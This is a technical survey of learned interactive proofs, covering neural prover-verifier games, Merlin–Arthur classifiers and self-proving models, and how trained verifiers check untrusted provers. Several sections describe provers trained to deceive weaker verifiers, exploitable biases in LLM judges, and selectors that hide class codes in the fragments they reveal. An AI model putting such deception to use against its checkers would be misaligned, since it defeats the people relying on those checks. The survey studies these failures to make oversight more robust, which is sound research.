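# Learned interactive proof protocols: Merlin–Arthur classifiers, neural interactive proofs and self-proving models

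## Interactive proofs and what changes when the parties are trained

An interactive proof is a way of checking a claim by questioning whoever makes it. The prover makes the claim and is powerful but untrusted. A trusted verifier with far less computing power questions the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. *Interactive Proofs and Arthur-Merlin Games* (Ré, 2004) describes the idea's two origins in the 1980s. László Babai wanted a broader notion of written proof, in which the verifier may toss coins. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff were working on cryptographic protocols in which one party convinces another of a fact without revealing anything else.

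Learned interactive proof protocols put trained models, usually neural networks, into one or more of these roles. The motive is to check individual answers, since a model's accuracy is only an average. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but not whether 42 is right. An interactive proof would let the student check that particular answer.

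Three designs come up most often. In neural interactive proofs, trained provers and a trained verifier exchange messages, often over several rounds. In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, a trained selector picks out a fragment of the input, and a trained classifier receives only that fragment. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed checking program. All three use the vocabulary of the classical theory, but not all of the classical guarantees apply to them.

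### Completeness, soundness and validity

The theory starts from a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a piece of code meets its specification, and the prover claims that the answer is yes. A protocol has completeness if some honest prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim with high probability. The completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from that prover. A protocol has soundness if the verifier rejects every false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. The prover may lie, have unlimited computing power and have read the verifier's program. The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim.

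Completeness needs only one good prover to exist, while soundness must hold against all provers. Goldreich (2008) explains this asymmetry in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* by noting that a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof. Both conditions are worst-case guarantees, meaning that they hold for each input separately and the only randomness comes from the parties' coin tosses.

Goldreich's definition sets the completeness error at zero and allows a soundness error of up to 1/2. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) use a looser condition, calling a proof system valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. This is the right threshold because a verifier that ignores the prover and accepts everything with some fixed probability always has errors that sum to exactly 1. If that probability is 0.8, for example, the completeness error is 0.2 and the soundness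 error is 0.8. When the sum is below 1, the verifier accepts any true claim, honestly argued, more often than any false one.

### Telling two graphs apart

The standard first example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone who knows the right relabelling can prove the graphs are isomorphic by writing it down. Proving that no relabelling works is much harder. Two graphs with 20 points each have about 2.4 quintillion candidate relabellings, and nobody knows a form of short written proof that rules them all out for every non-isomorphic pair.

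A verifier can still check the claim by asking one question. Both parties have the two graphs. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, shuffles its labels at random, sends the shuffled graph to the prover and asks which graph it came from. The verifier accepts if the prover answers correctly.

Suppose the first graph is a ring of six points and the second is a pair of separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, and every point touches two lines, so simple counts do not tell them apart. But shuffling the labels never changes whether a graph is in one piece or two, so the honest prover can check this and answer correctly every time. The completeness error is therefore zero. Suppose instead that the claim is false, because the second graph is also a six-point ring with its labels in a different order. Shuffling either graph then gives the same possible results with the same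 probabilities, so the message contains no information about the coin. Even a prover with unlimited computing power is right with probability exactly 1/2, which is the soundness error.

With six points, the verifier could settle the matter alone. The protocol becomes useful with large graphs, where the verifier still only has to shuffle and compare, but the prover has to recognise a shuffled graph. No polynomial-time method is known for doing that. (In this theory, a method is "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Goldreich tells the same protocol as a story about taste. Athena claims that nectar from the new jars is worse than nectar from the old ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each from a jar picked at random, and asks her to name the source of each.

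In this protocol the verifier's coin has to stay secret. A prover that knew the coin would pass every time, even with isomorphic graphs, as the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 9* (2023) points out. Interactive proofs in general don't need secret coins, since Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later showed how to convert any interactive proof into one where the verifier tosses its coins in the open, by adding two messages. But every protocol that gains anything from interaction needs the verifier to be unpredictable. If the verifier's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and send the answers in a single message, which would be an ordinary written proof. Goldreich adds a stronger result: a protocol with no soundness error, meaning the verifier can never be fooled into accepting a false claim, can prove only what a written proof could.

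### What repetition can repair

An error of 1/2 is too high for practical use, so the verifier repeats the question with a new coin and a new shuffle each time, and accepts only if every answer is right. A cheating prover learns nothing about the next coin from earlier rounds, so each round halves its chance of being accepted. After 20 rounds, that chance is 1 in 1,048,576.

Requiring the verifier to accept every run works here because the honest prover never fails. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts true claims with probability 0.7 and false ones with probability 0.5. The errors are 0.3 and 0.5, so this protocol is valid but unreliable. Requiring 20 acceptances in 20 runs would reject nearly all true claims as well as false ones, because 0.7²⁰ is less than 0.001. A simple majority vote would also fail, because the verifier accepts false claims in half the runs on average.

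A threshold between the two rates does work. Suppose the verifier runs the protocol 200 times and accepts the claim if at least 120 runs (60%) accept. A true claim is accepted in 140 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.5, and a false claim in 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. By the binomial distribution, a true claim falls short of 120 about once in 1,000 cases, and a false claim reaches it about 3 times in 1,000. The two error probabilities now add up to roughly 0.004, compared with 0.8 for a single run.

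Repeated runs can widen any gap between the two acceptance rates, but the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, according to Ré's notes. Rates of 0.52 and 0.5 would need about 20,000 runs, compared with 200 for rates of 0.7 and 0.5. For this reason, Hammond and Adam-Day's full definition of validity limits how quickly the gap can shrink as inputs get longer.

Repetition reduces error only if each run is a new chance to catch the same false claim. Classical soundness guarantees this because it bounds the error for each claim separately, over the verifier's own coin tosses. A trained verifier comes with no such bound. Suppose tests show that a neural network accepts false claims half the time. It might accept each false claim in half of its runs, in which case repetition works as before. Or it might accept half of the false claims in every run and never accept the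 others. The test score is the same in both cases, but in the second, 200 runs on a false claim that the network always accepts produce 200 acceptances, which raise the verifier's confidence without reducing its error.

Running a verifier repeatedly on the same input can show whether its mistakes are independent from run to run. If they were, a verifier with an error rate of 0.5 would be wrong in all of ten runs on about one input in a thousand. Hammond and Adam-Day ran their trained verifiers ten times on each test input and counted the inputs on which every run was wrong. This count is a much better guide than average accuracy to what repetition can achieve.

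Stuck errors are more serious when there is an adversary, because a prover may be able to steer towards them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, warn that good average performance can hide systematic failures in model-based checkers. They cite earlier findings that language models acting as judges agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover that has learned to write long answers for a judge that favours length will benefit in all 200 runs.

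### One message, many rounds, several provers

Complexity theorists compare protocols by the problems for which valid proofs exist under each set of rules. If the prover sends one message and the verifier tosses no coins, these problems form the class NP. Their yes-answers have short written proofs that are easy to check, such as a route through a graph that visits every point once. Letting the verifier toss coins while it checks that one message gives the class MA, named after Merlin, the all-powerful prover, and Arthur, the verifier, in Babai's version of the theory. With many rounds of messages, the verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation took (IP = PSPACE). With several provers that cannot talk to one another during the questioning, it can check even claims whose written proofs would be exponentially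 long (MIP = NEXP).

IP = PSPACE covers claims with no known short written proof, such as the claim that a graph has no route visiting every point exactly once. However, the number of rounds has to grow with the input. The University of Ottawa notes show that a protocol with any fixed number of rounds can be replaced by a single question and answer. IP = PSPACE therefore would not apply to a trained protocol that always stops after, say, eight messages, even if its players were perfect.

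Hammond and Adam-Day assign a complexity class to each trained protocol they compare: NP to an earlier game with a single message, MA to Merlin–Arthur classifiers, PSPACE to their own multi-round game and NEXP to its two-prover version. These classes describe what ideal players could achieve under the rules of the exchange. The theorems behind them are about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a verifier that can be any efficient program and a prover with unlimited computing power. A network of fixed size, trained on a finite set of examples, is neither. Gozon and Tian (2026) observe in *Self-Proving LLMs* that the theorems establish that an honest prover exists but not how to compute one. Hammond and Adam-Day write in their ethics statement that their methods lack the strength of the complexity results when applied to machine learning systems, in contrast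 to applications in cryptography.

Even with ideal players, the classical results would also be limited to computations with a full mathematical definition, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) stress in *How to Avoid Debate*. IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations that consult a black box, and for many of the tasks people would like to check, the most important black box is human judgement.

### Which party is trained

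In a self-proving model, only the prover is trained. Someone writes the verifier as a program for one particular task and proves its soundness by analysing the code. Gozon and Tian describe the verifier as classical code, such as a verifier.py file.

Soundness holds against every prover, including any model that training produces. If training goes badly, or if someone trains the model to deceive, the model will convince the verifier less often, which lowers completeness, but the verifier will still accept wrong answers no more often than the soundness error allows. Amit and colleagues accept this loss of completeness. They do not expect a trained prover to succeed on every input, and instead measure how often it convinces the verifier on typical ones, a quantity they call Verifiability.

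Neural interactive proofs and Merlin–Arthur classifiers train both the prover and the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier learns from labelled examples what to ask and when to accept, in a game whose losses reward good proving and good checking. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) train a classifier, Arthur, to classify an image from a small part of it. A helpful selector, Merlin, sends parts that should lead Arthur to the right class, and an adversarial one, Morgana, sends parts that should lead him to the wrong one. Arthur does not know which of them sent a part, and he may decline to answer.

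Completeness and soundness then change meaning. For Wäldchen and colleagues, completeness is how often Arthur gets the class right with Merlin's help, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to trick him into the wrong class. They measure both on a test set because they consider current models too complex for a realistic number of training examples to guarantee how the models will behave on new data.

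The proof of soundness is lost. This is a considerable loss because a proved bound covers every false claim and every prover, while a measured one covers only the false claims in the test set and the adversaries that were trained. If Morgana fails to fool Arthur on 99% of the test images, that is good evidence about this Morgana, but a better-trained one might fool him more often. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore need an assumption about how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin before they can draw conclusions from their measurements. In principle, one could analyse the trained network directly, as one analyses a program, but the formal methods needed take exponential time on neural networks and do not scale to the largest models.

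There is also less reason to trust a trained verifier. People can trust a hand-written one because they can read it and follow the argument for its soundness. Hammond and Adam-Day describe their verifier as a weaker but trusted AI system, but they assume that trust from the start, and nothing in the protocol establishes it.

Training the verifier opens up a much wider range of tasks, because it requires only labelled examples and not a formal specification. Writing a verifier by hand and proving it sound requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for arithmetic but not for which photographs show a boat. Gozon and Tian list the ambiguity of ordinary language among the open problems for self-proving models. The running example in *Neural Interactive Proofs* is code that has to satisfy a plain-English description, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the world for granted.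 Hammond and Adam-Day assume that turning such a description into a formal specification is impractical or impossible.

They also conjecture that interactive proofs will scale best to real systems if the verifier learns the protocol. That may be right for tasks like theirs, where no hand-written verifier is available. But then the labels have to define what counts as correct. If the people or test suites that produced them passed some faulty programs as correct, the verifier learns to accept faults of that kind. Its soundness is measured against labels from the same source, so the measurement will not show the problem.

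## Designing a training game whose solution is a valid proof

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Training a prover and a verifier together requires choosing a loss for each, and the models will learn whatever lowers their losses, whether or not it resembles proving and checking. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game, whose losses are meant to make playing well amount to proving and checking.

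Each player's loss depends on what the other player does, so training has no fixed minimum to aim for in either loss. Game theory uses equilibria instead. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best response. Ideally, the game's equilibria would be exactly the valid proof systems.

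### A game with one message

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sees the input and sends a single message. The verifier sees both and gives a probability that the claim is true. The verifier's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "true", whether or not the claim is true. Suppose the verifier gives "true" a probability of 0.9. If the claim is true, both losses are about 0.1. If it is false, the prover's loss is still about 0.1, but the verifier's is about 2.3.

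The prover therefore gains by helping on true claims and deceiving on false ones. If it had the same loss as the verifier, it would always help, and the verifier would never learn to resist deception. Anil and colleagues trained some verifiers this way and then trained provers to deceive them, and the verifiers accepted every false claim.

The order of play matters as much as the losses. A player moves by choosing a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings, which differ in which player moves first and when the players receive the input. In four of them, the verifier receives the input before it chooses its strategy, so it can choose one that gives the right answer for that input regardless of the message, without checking anything.

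If the prover commits first, its best strategy may be to convey nothing. Suppose a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier has to guess the bit from the prover's message alone, and the prover's objective is to make the verifier guess 1. The prover can send the true bit or a blank, but not the wrong bit. If it commits to sending the true bit, the verifier will be certain of 0 whenever the bit is 0, and the prover's loss will be infinite. If it commits to always sending a blank, the verifier can only give each value a probability of 1/2, and the prover's loss is about 0.69. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier guesses no better than chance.

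When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the input, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs of strategies. For example, if the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores all messages, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

In the remaining two orderings, the verifier commits first and learns the input afterwards. For these, Anil and colleagues proved that a pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is a complete and sound protocol. They assume that the verifier could use some perfect deterministic rule, one that a prover can satisfy for every true claim and that no prover can satisfy for any false one. If the verifier commits to such a rule, the prover responds with correct proofs and the verifier's loss is zero. Under a flawed rule, some true claim goes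 unproved or some false claim is accepted, so the verifier's loss is above zero. The verifier can always reduce that loss by switching to a perfect rule, so no flawed rule can be part of an equilibrium.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a similar equivalence for a game with two provers, one helpful and one "sneaky". The verifier's loss at equilibrium is also zero in this game.

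The game assumes a perfect rule, and therefore no soundness error, which limits it to problems in NP. Allowing errors would not help if the verifier stayed deterministic, because without coin tosses a given prover either fools the verifier on a given claim or fails to. The soundness error is then 0 or 1, and a valid system needs it to be 0. The game therefore excludes the test for non-isomorphic graphs, which depends on the verifier's secret coin.

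### When the verifier can make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that the equivalence fails when no perfect rule is available. In some one-message games a valid protocol exists, yet being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

Their example has four inputs, numbered 0 to 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. The prover sends a number from 0 to 3. The verifier has three rules: accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept everything. It picks one at random, with any probabilities it chooses. Suppose it uses the first rule with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8. It accepts message 0 with probability 3/8, message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 3 never.

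An honest prover can send 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The verifier accepts every true claim from this prover, so the completeness error is 0. The game allows only two other provers, and neither can get a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8. The completeness and soundness errors add up to 5/8, so the system is valid, but it is not an equilibrium. The prover can lower its loss by sending 2 instead of 0 when the input is 2, which raises the chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8. If inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability a, the prover's loss falls from a·log(64/9) to a·log(64/15), or from about 1.96a to 1.45a.

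This happens because validity only requires the honest prover to do well on true claims, whereas a prover at equilibrium must also cheat as well as it can on false ones. With a perfect verifier, cheating gains nothing, so the difference disappears. The example does rely on its short list of provers, since a prover that could send 1 for an even input would succeed every time.

The published tables swap the honest prover's messages, so they do not match the rest of the proof. The formulas in the text give the losses above. The sufficiency half of the example has a more serious problem. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an equilibrium in which the prover sends the input itself. For input 3, this prover would send 3, which the verifier accepts only under its third rule, although message 1 would succeed under all three. In the true equilibrium, recalculated from the formulas, the verifier uses each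 of its first two rules half the time. The errors are then 0 and 1/2, so this equilibrium is valid after all.

The proposition itself is correct, as a different example shows. Suppose the input is a false claim A with probability 0.8, a false claim B with probability 0.1, or a true claim C with probability 0.1. The prover knows a proof of C. The verifier can choose at random among three rules: reject only A, reject only B, or reject everything. The first two rules accept C only if the prover sends the proof.

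If the verifier uses each of the first two rules half the time, it always accepts C with its proof and accepts A and B half the time each. The errors are 0 and 1/2, so the system is valid. Its average log loss is 0.62, mainly because A is so common. This system is not an equilibrium, because the verifier can reduce its loss to 0.14, the lowest possible value, by using "reject only A" half the time and "reject everything" the other half. The result is an equilibrium in which the verifier is always right about A but accepts B and C half the time each. Both errors are then 1/2, so the system is not valid.

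The log loss favours the wrong system because it weights each claim by how often it comes up, whereas completeness and soundness count rare and common claims equally. The weighting makes no difference to a verifier that can get every claim right. A limited verifier has to make some mistakes, and minimising an average loss concentrates them on rare claims.

### A general game of messages

Hammond and Adam-Day respond by allowing longer conversations and changing the losses. Their general framework is a messaging game, in which players communicate through channels. Only a specified group of players can see the messages in each channel. The rules, which may involve chance, determine who can write in which channel at each step. A player can base its message on everything it has seen so far. The game ends when a decision appears in a special channel.

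A messaging game counts as a prover-verifier game if all players start by seeing the same input, a verifier makes the final decision, and four further conditions hold:

- The deciding verifier's loss falls as its accuracy rises.
- The verifiers cannot solve the task without help. If random messages replace the provers' messages, the verifiers' losses stay far above the minimum.
- Any prover could solve the task if the decision were its own.
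- The players' interests differ somewhere, so that some change lowers a verifier's loss without lowering a prover's.

Designing a protocol means choosing its players, channels, turns and losses. In the one-message game, the prover writes once and the verifier decides. In a Merlin–Arthur classifier, one of two selectors, picked at random, writes. With private channels to two provers, the verifier can question each without the other seeing, as in the multi-prover game mnip.

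### The nip game

The basic game of this kind, nip, has one prover and one verifier that take turns writing in a single channel until the verifier decides. Let c be the verifier's worst-case probability of rejecting a true claim, and let s be its worst-case probability of accepting a false one. The prover's loss is c − s, and the verifier's loss is c + s.

Suppose the verifier accepts every true claim at least 90% of the time, and the prover's most successful false claim is accepted 30% of the time. Then c is 0.1 and s is 0.3, so the verifier's loss is 0.4 and the prover's is −0.2. Lowering c reduces both losses, while raising s reduces the prover's loss and increases the verifier's.

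The prover's objective is therefore acceptance, whether the claim is true or false. In the experiments with language models, Hammond and Adam-Day instructed the prover to argue for accepting a program even if it was faulty. If the prover were rewarded when the verifier rejected false claims, it would give honest advice, and a low loss would show only that the verifier does well with such advice. They acknowledge the drawback that their game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

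With these losses, the verifier now prefers the valid system in the example with claims A, B and C, however rare B is. Its loss is 0 + 1/2 in the valid system and 1/2 + 1/2 in the invalid one, and no combination of the three rules gives a loss below 1/2.

The general argument is similar. Once the verifier has committed to a strategy, an ideal prover makes the completeness error c as low as that strategy allows when honest, and the soundness error s as high as it allows when dishonest. The verifier's loss is then c + s, which must be below 1 for a valid proof system. If a valid system exists, a verifier that minimises its loss will therefore find one.

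This is the idea behind Hammond and Adam-Day's Theorem 8. By this theorem, for any task that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium of nip, with the verifier moving first. Unlike the one-message result, the theorem allows coin tosses, many rounds and a soundness error above zero.

### How approximate the equilibrium is

In an approximate equilibrium, a player's loss may be worse than its best possible loss by up to some tolerance. The tolerances in Theorem 8 are large. The prover's is 1 minus the total error of the best valid system, on a loss that can only range from −1 to 1. The prover's tolerance is therefore 0.9 if that system has a total error of 0.1, and 1 if a perfect system exists. Hammond and Adam-Day define the verifier's tolerance so that the cut-off for its loss is always exactly 1.

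The tolerances have to be large because validity is a weak condition. A system with a total error of 0.99 is valid, as is one with a total error of 0.01, so an equivalence between validity and equilibrium has to count both as equilibria.

The proof works by contradiction in each direction. Suppose a system is valid but its prover could lower its loss by at least the tolerance. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the system's total error would be at least 1, so it could not be valid. In the other direction, suppose the total error is 1 or more. The verifier's loss is then at or above its cut-off, so the verifier could lower it by more than its tolerance, and the system is not an approximate equilibrium.

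An approximate equilibrium may therefore have little practical use. With a total error of 0.99, the verifier might accept true claims only 1 percentage point more often than false ones. Because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of that gap, reliably telling true claims from false ones would take about 80,000 runs.

The prover's tolerance also matters when testing a trained pair. If a prover's loss is 0.9 above its best, there may be a deception that works 90% of the time but that the prover has not found. The false claims it does make might all fail, making the verifier look sound. Theorem 8 covers this case by considering the most damaging prover within the tolerance, but nobody knows how to find that prover for a large network. A tighter tolerance would make the test more informative, because testing against an ideal prover within 0.05 of its best loss can miss at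 most 0.05 of soundness error. The theorem gives no reason to expect training to get that close, or to reach an equilibrium at all.

### Training for the worst case

The losses in nip depend on the worst case among all possible inputs, whereas training uses a finite sample. A verifier that is always wrong about one input in 10,000 and right about the rest has an average error of 0.0001 but a worst-case error of 1, and the sample may contain none of the inputs it gets wrong.

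The simplest approach is to minimise the average error on the sample and hope that the worst case improves with it. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 9 gives two conditions under which this works. First, with enough data, the worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error over all inputs, whatever strategies the players use. Second, strategies that minimise the average error on the sample must have a worst-case error on it within some allowance, ρ, of the lowest achievable. Then, with high probability, the trained system's worst-case error over all inputs is at most slightly more than ρ above the lowest possible. The paper's first version did not include ρ. Adding ρ makes the conditions easier to meet but weakens the conclusion, and if ρ is close to 1 the result guarantees almost nothing.

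They prove that the first condition holds when the inputs form a bounded space, every region has nonzero probability, and the chance of error changes only gradually between neighbouring inputs. The sample must then include an example from every small region. If there are 1,000 regions and the rarest has a probability of 1 in 10,000, their formula requires about 99,000 examples for 95% confidence. Inputs that can vary in many ways need far more regions.

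Gradual change is also a poor assumption for code. In the data for Hammond and Adam-Day's own code experiment, the median faulty program is seven character edits away from the correct one. A verifier that accepts everything is always right about the correct program and always wrong about the faulty one, so its chance of error jumps from 0 to 1 within seven edits. To catch such jumps, the sample would have to include programs fewer than seven edits apart throughout the space of possible programs.

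Another option is to add a third player, an adversary that picks one true claim and one false claim to try to maximize the verifier's total error on the two. The prover's and verifier's losses then depend on those two claims instead of the maximum over all claims. By Proposition 10, the approximate equilibria of this three-player game match those of nip when the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last.

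But the adversary must be able to produce any input and determine which claims are true. For code, that would require a reliable way to label newly written programs, which a fixed set of labelled examples does not provide. The equivalence also assumes that the adversary finds the worst claims. If a trained adversary misses some, the losses will look better than they should.

### Letting the verifier move first

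A Stackelberg equilibrium is harder to train for than a Nash equilibrium, because the verifier has to take the prover's response into account. A toy game illustrates the difference. The verifier chooses its leniency, v, and the prover chooses how far to exploit it, p. The prover's loss is (p − v)², so its best response is to set p equal to v. The verifier's loss is (v − 1)² + p², because leniency helps it accept true claims but exploitation hurts it.

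A verifier that treats p as fixed chooses v = 1. The prover then moves to p = 1, and the verifier's loss is 1. A verifier that accounts for p following v instead minimises (v − 1)² + v², so it chooses v = 1/2 and halves its loss to 1/2.

Ordinary gradient descent leads to the first outcome. It adjusts v according to its direct effect on the verifier's loss, which has slope 2(v − 1). To reach the second outcome, the verifier must add the indirect effect: a change in v causes an equal change in p, and a change in p affects the verifier's loss with slope 2p. For neural networks, where v and p are long lists of parameters, the combined slope is

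∇ᵥLᵥ − ∇ₚLᵥ (∇²ₚLₚ)⁻¹ ∇ₚᵥLₚ

Here Lᵥ and Lₚ are the two losses, and ∇ᵥ and ∇ₚ are slopes with respect to the verifier's and the prover's parameters. The part before the minus sign is the direct effect, and the rest is the indirect effect. The verifier multiplies the whole expression by its learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. (The published update lacks the brackets that would make this clear.)

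The prover follows its own gradient with a much higher learning rate, so it stays close to its best response as the verifier slowly changes. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2020 proof by Tanner Fiez and colleagues that this procedure, with high probability, converges to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts near one. "Local" means that the verifier might still do better with a very different strategy. In the toy game, a verifier that ignores the indirect effect ends up at v = 1 however quickly the prover responds, so a fast prover is not enough by itself.

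The hardest term to compute is (∇²ₚLₚ)⁻¹, the inverse of the prover's Hessian. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each of the prover's parameters, so a prover with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Methods that avoid writing out the table still have to compute the effect of its inverse, which Hammond and Adam-Day consider intractable for large provers.

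LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is an approximation that takes less compute. It replaces the inverse Hessian with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier accounts for one training step by the prover rather than the prover's full response. In the toy game, with a prover learning rate of 0.1, LOLA leads to v = 5/6 and a loss of about 0.72, which is between the other two outcomes. LOLA can fail to converge, although combining it with a related method restores local convergence in some games.

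How much the indirect effect matters in nip depends on the prover. If the prover can adjust its behaviour on true claims without affecting its behaviour on false ones, then at its best response it has already made c as low and s as high as it can. A small change in its parameters barely changes either, so the indirect effect is close to zero and a fast prover may be enough. The effect matters more for a prover of limited capacity, which may get better at deceiving only by getting worse at proving true claims.

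The direction of training can even reverse depending on which player anticipates the other's response. Anil and colleagues analysed gradient descent in the game with the hidden bit. When the prover takes the verifier's current strategy as given, it learns to send 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to answer 1 only when it receives a 1. When the prover's gradient includes the verifier's expected response, the gradient changes sign and the prover learns to send only blanks.

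Anil and colleagues trained for Nash equilibria in their experiments because the Stackelberg calculation required too much computation. In the hidden-bit experiment, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, although a game led by the verifier calls for updating the prover faster. They justify searching for Nash equilibria on the grounds that every verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium, so one can find a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it is also a Stackelberg equilibrium. To test this, they froze the verifier, kept training the prover against it, and checked whether the prover could find a new way to deceive it.

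For their graph task, Hammond and Adam-Day used independent PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each player improves its own reward and treats the other as part of its surroundings. They report a single learning rate of 0.003, with no separate rates for a fast prover and a slow verifier. For the code task, they used expert iteration. In each of eight rounds, the models played the game, and each was then trained only on the conversations in which it had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were the conversations that ended in a correct decision. Neither task used the Stackelberg update, LOLA or an adversary that chooses inputs. PPO and expert iteration both improve average success, so Theorem 8 gives no guarantee about the networks they produced.

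## Merlin–Arthur classifiers: the protocol and its guarantee

Merlin–Arthur classifiers have a guarantee that does not depend on the prover and verifier reaching an equilibrium. This matters because nobody can tell whether a trained pair is close to the equilibria in Theorem 8. Wäldchen and colleagues use two error rates, which anyone can measure on test data however well or badly the networks have trained, to derive a lower bound on how much the fragment shown to the classifier reveals about the class. The aim is interpretability, so that a person who looks at the fragment can trust that it is real evidence for the classification. The derivation needs one assumption about the data and one about the adversary, and both are hard to check.

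### How a selector and a classifier can cheat

The simplest design has only two networks. A selector picks a small part of the input, a classifier predicts the class from that part alone, and training rewards both for correct predictions. Because the selector receives the whole input, it can determine the class and encode it in its choice of part. The classifier can then be accurate even if the parts it receives would not otherwise indicate the class.

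Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither helps to tell them apart. But if the selector shows sea whenever the photograph contains a boat, and sky whenever it contains an island, the classifier can still be right every time. All the sea fragments it receives come from photographs of boats, even though only half of the photographs with sea are of boats.

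Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, described this failure in text classifiers and called it degeneration. A selector could show the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, or a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. In an extreme case, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained an existing method, L2X, to classify handwritten digits from a single revealed pixel, and it was right 96% of the time. The pixel's position encodes the digit. A 28 by 28 image has 784 positions, and a code for ten digits needs only ten. They also proved that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of revealed features has its optimum at one feature or none.

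A code can arise even if the selector does not aim for one. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to pick a random tenth of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A classifier trained on these snippets learned to predict the reviewer's opinion of the aroma with about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real opinion. The 95% is partly overfitting, since the snippet classifier did much worse on new reviews. In joint training, however, the selector is rewarded for strengthening any chance pattern the classifier picks up, which can turn the pattern into a code that also works on new data.

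### Adding an adversary

One remedy is to check what the selector leaves out. Yu and colleagues added a third network that predicts the class from the rest of the text, and they penalised the selector when this network's predictions were accurate. Under the boat-and-island code, the boat stays in the unselected part, where the third network can use it. The selector therefore has to reveal most of the useful evidence.

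*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the kind of adversary that Merlin–Arthur classifiers use. The method trains two selectors and a discriminator for each class. For the positive class in a set of reviews, one selector picks words from positive reviews and the other from negative reviews. Both try to convince the discriminator that their words came from a positive review.

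Suppose commas appear in 90% of both positive and negative reviews, and the honest selector shows a comma from 80% of the positive ones. The adversary can show a comma from 80% of the negative ones, so the discriminator can't use commas to distinguish the two classes. Now suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones. The adversary can show it from at most 2% of negative reviews, because a selector can only show what a review contains. The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in the review's true class than in the other.

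Chang and colleagues proved this for a simplified case. They treated a review as an unordered collection of words that appear independently of each other given the class. They also assumed that selectors choose each word independently and that the players are optimal. Real text violates the independence assumptions, since "not" changes what "good" means. The proof also gives no quantitative bound, so we cannot use it to draw conclusions from a trained discriminator's error rate about the words the discriminator received.

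Liu and colleagues used a similar attacker on ordinary selector–classifier pairs to search for fragments of a review that would make the classifier choose the opposite class. It succeeded very often. This is good but not conclusive evidence of codes, because an attacker can also succeed without one by quoting a real complaint from a mostly favourable review. The researchers then trained the classifier to give both classes a probability of 1/2 on the attacker's fragments. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, and in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the selected words overlapped more with passages that people had marked as relevant.

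### The three players and their losses

Wäldchen and colleagues use one set of players for all classes. Merlin and Morgana each receive the whole input and may reveal a limited part of it, such as at most k pixels of an image. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the selection, and he assigns a probability to each class and to "don't know". In training, Merlin and Morgana know the correct class. Each can be a neural network that outputs a selection in one step, or a search procedure that looks for the best selection for each image separately.

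The losses are

L(Merlin) = −log p(correct), for the part that Merlin sent

L(Morgana) = −log [p(correct) + p(don't know)], for the part that Morgana sent

L(Arthur) = (1 − γ) · L(Merlin) + γ · L(Morgana)

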